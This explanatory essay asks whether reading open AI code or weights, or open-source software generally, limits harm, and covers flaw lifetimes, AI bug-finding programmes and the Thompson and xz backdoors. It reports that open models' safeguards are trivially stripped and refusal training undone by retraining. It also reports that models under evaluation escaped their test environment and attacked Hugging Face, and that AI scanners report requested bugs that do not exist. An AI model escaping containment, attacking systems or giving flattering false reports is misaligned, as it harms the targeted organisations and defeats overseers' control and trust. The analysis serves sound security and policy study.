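# Whether inspecting open-source AI code or weights can limit its harms

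## What can be read in an open AI system, and who can limit what it does

An open AI system is one whose developer has published some or all of its parts, so that other people can download, study, change and run them on their own computers. The practice comes from open-source software, whose authors share a program's code and let others change it. AI developers most often publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

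Open models are now close behind the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open models. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Supporters of open release consider it a safety advantage that anyone can examine such systems. The size of that advantage depends on what the developer published, what an examiner can learn from it, and who can limit what the system does.

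### The parts of a system and what a release contains

An AI product such as a chatbot has several parts. One is the code that runs the model, which a programmer can read like any other program. It loads the model's weights, passes the user's text through them and returns the result. The weights are numbers that hold what the model has learned. During training, separate code adjusts them using a very large set of examples. A language model's training data can run to trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, according to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. A company that offers the model as a service usually adds filters, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

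The filters in a hosted product are not part of the model's weights. OpenAI titled its 2025 document *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, using "model card" rather than "system card", because other people would build the two open-weight models into systems of their own. OpenAI warned that some of those people would have to add safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

"Open weight" and "open source" therefore mean different things. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI, which requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private if the developer publishes a full description of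 it. The terms must also let anyone use the system for any purpose and modify it, expressly including changes to its output. A system whose licence forbids any use, even a dangerous one, therefore does not meet the definition.

Most well-known releases stop short of this standard. On the *Kimi K3* page of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI offers code and 2.8 trillion weights under its own licence but lists no training data. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and only the code for running them, which makes them open-weight rather than open-source according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Olmo 3, from the US research institute Ai2, comes much closer to the standard. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the release includes the full training data, the code, the training logs and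 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that the word "open" often overstates how much an outsider can see, since nobody can rebuild a model without its training code and data. The missing parts also limit what an inspector can find. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study in which Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. With only the weights, the researchers would have seen good test scores but could not have searched the training text for the copies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from Nigerian English in its training data,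 but outsiders who lack the data can only guess.

### Reading, predicting and constraining

Suppose a developer publishes this short program:

```
def answer(request):
    if "pick a lock" in request:
        return "Request refused."
    return model(request)
```

The two middle lines block any request that contains the words "pick a lock". The last line sends everything else to the model. Everyone who downloads the program can read the blocking rule and predict what it will do, including its mistakes. It will block a request from a novelist whose burglar has to pick a lock, but allow a question about how to open a lock without the key.

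A reader can see that the last line of the program calls a model but cannot tell, from that line or from the model's weights, what the model will answer. Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, and no single one of them is a readable rule like the second line of the program. People can also inspect a model by running it and reading its output, but this covers only the requests they think to try. Programmers improve open-source software by proposing small changes to the original project. Nobel and colleagues point out that programmers cannot do this with confidence for a model when they cannot interpret its behaviour or foresee what a change will do to it.

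Constraining the system is another separate matter, because anyone with a copy of the program can delete the two middle lines, after which every request goes to the model. Publishing the program makes the rule as easy to find for a burglar who wants to remove it as for a reviewer who wants to repair it.

Now suppose the developer publishes the same text but runs the program only on its own server. A user can delete the rule from a copy at home, but the server will still apply it. The rule limits users of the server because the developer controls the running copy, and it would do so even if the developer had kept it secret. Secrecy might make the rule slightly more effective, since a user who has read it knows to write "open" instead of "pick".

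Users can remove the filters around an open model as easily as the two lines of the toy rule; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling them as trivial. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so there is no line to delete, but further training can undo it. A developer that hosts its model can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. According to NTIA, a developer that releases the weights can no longer control or see what people do with the model.

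Users also find wordings that get past the safeguards of closed models, and the weights of a very large open model are of little use without the machines to run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, argues that the cost of running and retraining the largest open models confines most of the risk to well-resourced actors. It adds that such an actor can remove the safeguards once and republish the model, and ordinary users then need only download it.

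### Three sources of harm and four questions

Harm from an open system can come from a flaw, a planted fault or misuse. A flaw is a mistake, such as the lock rule's failure to catch a reworded question. A planted fault is a defect that someone hid on purpose. For example, a contributor might slip in a line that switches the rule off whenever a request contains a certain code word. In misuse, the system works as its makers built it, but the person running it uses it to cause harm.

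How far publication helps against a problem depends on whether the problem is visible in what the developer published, whether anyone finds it, whether anyone can fix it, and whether the fix reaches every copy in use. If any of these conditions isn't met, the harm remains for at least some people.

The flaw in the lock rule is easy to see and takes a minute to fix, but someone competent has to look at the rule to find it. Advocates of open-source software have long held that bugs are easy to catch when many people read the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the weaker claim that, for open-weight models, a wider pool of examiners makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will identify a harmful flaw.

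A flaw in the weights can be harder to repair than one in code, because the causes may lie in training data or design choices that outsiders cannot see. Nobel and colleagues note that a company finding such a flaw may end up asking the original developer to fix it, much as the customer of a closed model would.

The host of a closed model installs a correction once for all users. The developer of an open model can only publish a new version, and Tse and colleagues stress that the correction works only where people who built on the old version choose to adopt the new one. The old version stays in circulation. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could take the file down.

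The first two questions are harder when someone planted the fault, because that person has tried to make the answer to both "no". They can hide the fault where readers seldom look, or in a part that the release leaves out, such as the training data. Once someone exposes the fault, though, nearly everyone who runs the system wants it removed.

Most people who run a flawed system would welcome a repair, but a repair meant to prevent misuse works against the person who would have to install it. For example, someone who wants to break into a company's network may have a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. The company's own security staff would want the same ability from the model, so a reader who went through the system line by line might find nothing wrong with it. If the developer released an update that made the model refuse such work, the intruder would keep the old copy,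 because finding weaknesses is their reason for having the model.

Nobel and colleagues accept that many outsiders probing a model can uncover ways to misuse it, and that developers can then design better safeguards. But they consider misuse an even bigger danger than faults in a model's design, because bad actors can use published weights to get around those safeguards.

### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

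In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials were considering action against Chinese open models, and on 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 250 companies and organisations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) named Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, as the most prominent holdout.

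Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signatories argue that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams", while closed ones can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They add that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. They concede in the same passage that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

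The claim and the concession are compatible because the claim concerns whether any of many teams can find and fix a problem, while the concession concerns whether the fix reaches every copy. Discovery and repair by many teams matter most for flaws and planted faults. Against misuse, the letter's case has to rest on its argument about defenders. An incident that same month gave this argument some support. Models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC, in a report preserved in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, that staff first turned to Anthropic's Fable 5 to analyse the attack. Its guardrails could not identify Hugging Face as the defender. With the open-weight GLM 5.2, staff contained the attack "very quickly".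 Hugging Face benefited from having a capable model that no outside provider could restrict, though an attacker would have had the same freedom. It did not have to read the weights to get this benefit.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in a blog post that Axios reported on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control. He disputed that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly and with widely available materials,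 while a defence would take years even in the best case.

Amodei's "necessarily" is a little stronger than the letter's wording. The letter says openness "may" be among the most important paths to safety, though it states without qualification that open models let a broad community develop safeguards and improve models over time. Neither side thinks a developer can take weights back, and both want serious evaluation, but they disagree about when it should happen and who should insist on it. The letter asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and favours protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and he admits that the testing would have to be global to be effective.

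Testing of that kind could settle part of the argument, because it can measure what a particular model can do for someone trying to misuse it. It is less clear how a test before release could show whether outside teams, given the weights, would invent better safeguards, since that work happens afterwards. The case for restrictions faces a similar difficulty. NTIA observed in 2024 that most research on capabilities uses models already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might become available only after its release.

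Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, which open models undercut on price. Max von Thun, a competition policy expert at the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thought many of the safety worries were "very genuinely held", but he also described Anthropic and OpenAI as commercially vulnerable. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open weights allow more open research and testing, but they also bring more potential for misuse and give attackers more to work on, and methods for defending open-weight models are less well studied.

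The disagreement continued in November 2026. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, answered that people can fix the vulnerabilities they can see. Princen went further than Amodei, who wrote in July that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk.

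## Reading the source code: how well public review finds and fixes flaws

Gilbert's answer to Princen, that people can fix the vulnerabilities they can see, restates a founding idea of open-source software. The American programmer Eric Raymond wrote in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test and read a program, almost any problem will be obvious to one of them, and the fix will be obvious to someone, perhaps a different person. He was writing about mistakes, not planted faults such as the one a contributor hid in the compression tool xz.

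Critics accept that publication lets more people read code but doubt that many do. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, quotes the security specialist Elias Levy: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" Raymond's claim is hard to refute as worded, since a defender can always say that a bug survived because too few people read the code. Researchers can more easily test how long flaws last in code that anyone can read, and whether closed code does any better.

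### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A computer could check that an encrypted connection was still alive by sending a short "heartbeat" message and stating its length. The other side was supposed to send the same message back, but OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent one word and gave its length as 64 kilobytes, the server returned the word followed by whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and the server's private keys.

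A volunteer contributed this code at the end of 2011, and a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed it before accepting it. It was then public for more than two years. In spring 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the missing check, which took a few lines to add.

Log4Shell, a flaw in the library Log4j, lasted longer. Java programs use Log4j to keep a log of events, and in 2013 its developers added a feature that let a log entry contain an instruction to look something up at a network address. Log4j followed these instructions even in text that came from strangers. An attacker could type one line into a website's login box, and when the server logged it, the server would fetch a program from the attacker's address and run it. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the problem in November 2021, eight years after the feature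 was added.

Both flaws were easy to understand once someone had pointed them out, and that part of Raymond's claim holds up well. Finding them was harder. To find Heartbleed, a reader had to notice that a line was missing. The Log4j feature worked as its developers intended, and a reader had to connect it with the fact that thousands of other programs log whatever users type.

### How long flaws last

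Two notorious flaws may not be typical. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and OpenSSL. They defined a vulnerability's lifetime as the time from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. The date of the fix is easy to find, but they had reliable dates of introduction for only 1,171 vulnerabilities. For most of the others, they took the lines around each fix, looked up when developers had last changed them, and averaged the dates. A single estimate can be off by years, but when they tested the method on flaws with known dates, the errors largely cancelled out and the average lifetime was only 117 days too long.

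The average lifetime of a flaw was 1,501 days, or about four years. Flaws in Chromium, the code underlying Google's Chrome browser, lasted about two years on average, and flaws in OpenSSL lasted about seven. Heartbleed was found sooner than the average OpenSSL flaw.

The lifetimes fit an exponential curve, on which the share of flaws still present *t* days after their introduction is about e^(−*t*/1501). About 78% remain after one year, 50% after a little under three years and 9% after ten. On this curve, a flaw that has survived for five years is no more likely to be removed in the following year than a new one, so the age of a piece of code is weak evidence that readers have cleared it of flaws. The data also exclude flaws that nobody has found yet. However, vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest, which Alexopoulos and colleagues read as a possible sign that some older parts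 have matured.

The researchers also looked for an effect from fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual input to make it fail. Linux developers began using them widely around 2016. Fuzzers are best at finding memory errors, but memory flaws in Linux continued to last about as long as other kinds. One fuzzer led to more than 3,000 repairs in Linux, but most of those bugs were never entered in the public register of vulnerabilities, so the study could have missed some of the benefit.

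An older study gives Raymond more support. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined seven and a half years of vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported, 87 were already in the code when the study period began, and half of these took at least 2.6 years to find. However, reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first part of the period to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that about two-thirds of the old flaws had been found. They could not measure how hard people were looking, and reports would also have fallen if people had lost interest in the old code, even with many flaws left.

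Schryen compared 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, grouping those with similar functions, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. He found no significant difference in how severe the published vulnerabilities were, and no clear difference in how quickly they appeared. The median share of vulnerabilities still unpatched was 17.6% for open packages and 30.4% for closed ones. The gap between Microsoft's own products was larger, with 66% unpatched in Internet Explorer 7 and only 4% in Office 2003. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open.

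A statistical test on 17 packages could easily miss a moderate advantage for either open or closed software. The comparison also covers only published vulnerabilities, and a closed vendor can fix a flaw without telling anyone. Still, if public review were as effective as Raymond's sentence suggests, the comparison should have shown a large gap.

### AI reviewers

All these studies predate the AI models that can now read code for flaws. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at the code-hosting site GitHub, explained his team's method in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026). The model first lists the program's components, the places where outside data can enter and what each part is meant to do. The intended use matters because running a command may be the purpose of one function but a security hole in another. The model then looks for inconsistencies,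 such as an access check that guards several entry points but is missing from a similar one.

In 2026, Anthropic used a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source code for flaws. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Security specialists, nearly all of them at six outside firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. The share of real flaws may be different among the model's other findings. One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library with a good reputation that runs on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that a browser uses to recognise a bank's website.

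Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to reviewing code, and the cost is modest. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Log4j and many other projects, scanned 230 of its code repositories in three days in August, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026). The median price of GitHub's most thorough automatic review of a proposed change is $7.90, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

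GitHub measured how many bugs the models miss, which a count of discoveries cannot show, using a benchmark built from 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With $3 to spend on each review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs and missed about a third. The best single-model setup caught 61.3%. A longer and more expensive audit might do better, but these reviewers also fall short of the "all" in Raymond's claim.

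### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic's totals have grown since May, but most of the findings have not yet led to a fix. On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard showed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 94.2% valid. Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had received 5,087 reports across 680 projects and acknowledged 3,635. Anthropic knew of 629 flaws that maintainers had patched.

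The first big loss of findings comes before maintainers hear of them, because someone has to reproduce each one and judge whether it matters. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone on to maintainers by that route, partly for lack of capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly, without the independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them in that form. Help Net Security also describes a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, in which the automated analysis took about 10 hours and checking its results took about 80. Of the 312 candidate flaws, 99 were confirmed.

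False alarms are a large part of that work. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, told CyberScoop that AI scanners had made it harder to sort real bugs from false ones, partly because the tools tend to report the bugs users ask for even when none exist. Yet according to Anthropic, Cloudflare's own team considered Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Both can be true, since maintainers also receive many reports from weaker tools and less careful users.

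After someone reports a flaw, a maintainer has to write a fix that doesn't break programs relying on the old behaviour, then test and release it. Microsoft and GitHub ran a trial in the autumn to see whether better reports would help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe turning thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The Czech site Centrum.cz puts the starting number at 9,791 in *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*.

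The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes a trial in which Microsoft and GitHub looked for flaws in six open-source projects and suggested fixes. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers reproduced the remaining problems by hand and worked out a fix for each. The manual checks took about two days per project. Two of the projects, AutoGPT (a system for building agents) and FastMCP (a toolkit for connecting models to other programs), were AI software. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release.

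The security firm Trail of Bits also writes patches itself, an approach it announced in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By August, its *Issues found* listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, with fixes merged for 466.

| Programme | Raw AI findings | Reports | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 released (12%) |
| Microsoft and GitHub, 15 November 2026 | 9,791 | 99 | 55 made (56%), of which 14 released |
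| Trail of Bits, August 2026 | – | 2,036 | 466 merged (23%) |

The programmes count different things, so their percentages can't be read as a ranking. Anthropic counts only fixes that maintainers have released, and on that measure the trial's 14 out of 99 is hardly better. Many of Anthropic's reports were also only days old, and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is made public. Microsoft and GitHub chose projects that already received money from a GitHub security fund. The best evidence that help with repairs leads to more fixes is Stöckli's statement that maintainers fix 95% of what his team reports, though his team also chooses what to report. He credits the human check of every report, a working demonstration of each flaw and his colleagues' help in writing and testing the fix.

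A released fix still has to reach the copies in use. Java4Shell was a flaw in OpenJDK, the basis of most Java software, that could let a stranger run programs on a server. OpenJDK's developers fixed it on 17 November 2026. Two days later, according to GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026), Red Hat's version of Linux had no fix and Debian had one only in its unstable edition. People who had bundled Java into larger packages had to rebuild those packages too.

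Attackers can use that interval. Higgins reports in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that in October researchers at OpenAI found a serious vulnerability in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of the web. Details of two PHP flaws leaked before the planned release. Ondřej Surý, a Czech engineer who packages PHP for two versions of Linux, told The Indian Express in *Who keeps the internet running* that people immediately began using AI to search for the flaws, and that the maintainers had to bring the release forward by a day. Japan's finance ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and Wikipedia's parent organisation took services offline as a precaution.

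### Overloaded maintainers and the decision to close

A handful of volunteers do much of the work on PHP as a side project, which is common for open-source software. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that, until recently, a popular project received two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once. Many senders can't answer questions about their reports because an AI agent found the problem and wrote the report. A maintainer of the image-processing software ImageMagick told 商傳媒 that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to understand a security report before starting on the repair.

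Some maintainers have responded by pausing security work. The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, accepted no security reports in July 2026. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that no emergency arose, but the foundation still published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total up to then. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports. *GitHub backs Alpha-Omega with fresh open source funds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that six AI and cloud companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, committed $12.5 million to open-source security in March.

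Cal.com, a company that makes scheduling software, drew a different conclusion. In 2026 it closed the code of its main product, which had been open since the start, arguing that AI lets attackers search public code for weaknesses cheaply and systematically. The reasoning has some merit. If models find flaws in hours and maintainers need weeks to repair them, publishing the code gives attackers time to exploit them. Cal.com also runs its product on its own servers, so outsiders without the code have no copy of the program to examine either and must probe the live service.

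Closing the code does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and attackers can still search those for flaws that remain in the current version. It also shuts out well-meaning reviewers just when reading code has come to take little effort, and excludes the company from programmes that scan open-source code for free. Secrecy also does not prevent people from using AI to analyse software that customers install themselves. Microsoft found more than 1,100 vulnerabilities in Windows in October 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11*, and attackers use its patches to work out what flaws they fix, while many companies take over a month to install the patches.

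The strongest evidence for closed code is speed of repair. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, far more than open-source maintainers had patched. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses fixing their own code instead of having to go through volunteers. Paid staff with authority over the code can work just as fast when the code is public. Cal.com already had such staff before it closed its code, so it gained only concealment and lost outside help. Schryen's finding that the vendor matters more than openness supports this, though his data come from a time when searching code was slow and expensive for everyone.

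### What no method can decide for every program

Even if a project had unlimited human and AI readers and fixed every flaw they found, those readers would have no general method for reading a program and being certain what it will do. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem concerns a program's behavior, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, not its text. For any behavioral property that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can read an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has that property.

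The proof is short. Take the property "gives out a certain lock-picking guide in response to at least one request", and suppose that someone has written a perfect checker for it. Let `leaky` be a program that does give out the guide. Now choose any other program `P` and any input `x`, and write this:

```
def combined(request):
    P(x)
    return leaky(request)
```

The second line runs `P` on `x` and ignores the result. If `P` finishes, `combined` then does exactly what `leaky` does and gives out the guide. If `P` runs for ever, `combined` never reaches its last line and gives out nothing. So the checker's answer for `combined` reveals whether `P` finishes on `x`. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input. If one existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will finish, and then does the opposite.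 The perfect checker therefore can't exist either. The same construction works for any other property that a never-ending program lacks, and if such a program has the property, the argument can be applied to the property's opposite.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It describes a containment program that examines an AI system and its input, predicts whether running the system would harm people, and stops it if so. If the last line of `combined` were replaced with one that causes harm, a perfect predictor of harm would again solve Turing's problem. The paper concludes that no such containment program can work for every possible system, and that deciding whether a machine is superintelligent faces the same difficulty.

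The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. Turing and Rice showed that no single method can always be right about all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about particular programs. Anyone can prove, for instance, that the lock rule from the previous section never lets through a request containing the words "pick a lock". In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. A checker can also approve only programs it can prove harmless, though it will then reject some harmless ones. And a program that must stop after a fixed number of steps is certain to finish.

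Proofs of this sort need an exact statement of what the program must never do. The seL4 team could write one for an operating system. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that "harm" has a definition, but nobody has one precise enough for a proof checker to use. For an AI product, the proof would also have to cover the model's answers, and these depend on weights, which contain no readable rules.

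## Checking that the software or model in use is the one that was inspected

The 2009 proof about seL4 covers its C source code, the text that programmers write and review. Computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. Someone who has read every line of the source still has to establish that the program on their computer was built from it, with nothing added. Similarly, the model file that a user downloads may differ from the model that researchers tested.

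### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could use this gap and leave no trace in the source code. A compiler is often written in the language it translates, so people use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson built his attack in three steps.

The first is a program that prints its own complete text. This sounds impossible but is a standard exercise for programmers.

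The second step shows that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. In C, the characters `\v` stand for a vertical tab, which computers store as the number 11. When a programmer first adds `\v` to the compiler, the source has to give the number 11, because the existing compiler can't yet translate `\v`. Once the new compiler works, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`, and the compiler will translate it correctly. The number then appears nowhere in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.

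In the third step, Thompson replaced the number with two malicious rules in the compiler's source. When the compiler translated Unix's login program, the first rule made it insert code that accepted a password Thompson had chosen. When it translated a compiler, the second rule made it insert both rules again, using the technique of the self-printing program. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the result and deleted the two rules from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source got a compiler with both rules in it, and anyone who used that compiler on the clean login program got a login program that accepted the secret password.

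Thompson really wrote this code, and in 2023 he sent it to the programmer Russ Cox, who ran it on a simulated Unix machine. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) reports that the attack took 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. From the same clean source, the uncompromised compiler produced a 10,724-byte file and the compromised one a 12,918-byte file. In the 1970s, Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the compromised compiler. A bug in his code made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this and eventually broke the mechanism but, according to Thompson, never worked out what it was.

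Thompson's demonstration supports the conclusion that reading a program's source code tells you little about the compiled version unless you also have reason to trust the compiler. His own conclusion was broader, that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", which taken literally would rule out nearly all software. Attackers have used simpler versions of his technique. In 2015 someone circulated a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, that added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps whose developers had written nothing malicious.

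### Wheeler's check

In his 2009 dissertation, the American computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a way to detect Thompson's attack, building on a suggestion by Henry Spencer. He explains it on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose that `A` is a suspect compiler, `s` is its published source code, and `T` is a compiler for the same language from somebody else. In its simplest form, the check has four steps:

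```
T compiles s, which gives B
B compiles s, which gives B2
A compiles s, which gives A2
compare A2 with B2
```

`A` and `B` contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if `A` has not been tampered with, both do exactly what `s` describes, so their outputs, `A2` and `B2`, should be identical to the last bit. If `A` contains Thompson's rules, it will copy them into `A2`. `B2` will not contain them, because `A` was not used to make it, so the two files will differ. An attacker could escape detection only by planting the same rules in `T` as well. That is hard because the person doing the check chooses `T`, can choose it long after the attack, and can even write a small, slow compiler for the purpose.

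A match shows that the source code accurately describes the compiler, so people can inspect the compiler by reading its source. It does not show that the source is harmless. The developers of several Linux systems have applied the check to GNU Mes, a small compiler from which they can build an entire operating system, and got identical results on three systems. Wheeler considers this only limited evidence, because all three used versions of the same second compiler. The check requires the source code, so it is an advantage of open software, but someone has to make the effort to run it.

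### Fingerprints and reproducible builds

For most people, Thompson's attack is less of a concern than the more ordinary problem of downloading a file that differs from the one its developers made. They can detect this by comparing the two files' fingerprints. A program such as `sha256sum` computes a 64-character fingerprint from a file's contents, and in practice two files that differ by even one byte never have the same fingerprint.

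Otto Kekäläinen, in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, gives an example using the compression tool xz. Kekäläinen works on Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, and he compared Debian's copy of the source code with the one on the xz developers' own site. With the middle of each fingerprint left out, the result was:

```
0b54f79d...7513cd9e   Debian's copy
0b54f79d...7513cd9e   the developers' copy
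```

The two files are identical, so a review of one also applies to the other. The match does not show whether the developers were honest.

A reproducible build extends the comparison from source code to the compiled program. Two people compile the same source on separate machines and compare the fingerprints of the results. If the fingerprints match, either both machines are clean or someone has tampered with both in the same way. The fingerprints often differ for innocent reasons, because many compilers record the time, the folder or the user's name in the program. When Cox recompiled Thompson's compiler, the new copy differed from the old one in six bytes, because each contained the name of its source file. Developers have to remove all such differences before they can treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

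Even when builds are reproducible, someone has to check that the programs match their published source. Cox observes that almost nobody does this for the programs in a Linux distribution.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker exploited this neglect. Many Linux systems depend on xz, which a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, had maintained for years as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, followed by others. In 2022 people who seem to have existed only as email addresses began complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

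*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) classifies everything Jia Tan did on the project. In 2023 this was mostly maintenance, such as handling translations and looking after the systems that build and test the software. The work was useful, but it also gave the attacker control over how source code became a release.

The attack came in February 2024 and had two parts. The larger part was machine code, which Jia Tan disguised as test files and added to the public repository, where the project's source code is kept online. Testing a compression tool requires damaged and unusual compressed files, and a note in the repository had long explained that many of them had no readable source. The smaller part was a change to a script that helps build the program. The changed script unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into xz. Jia Tan left this change out of the repository and put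 it in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download to make their own packages.

On systems such as Debian and Fedora, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of xz. The hidden code took over one of that program's functions, so anyone with the right secret key could run commands on the machine without logging in.

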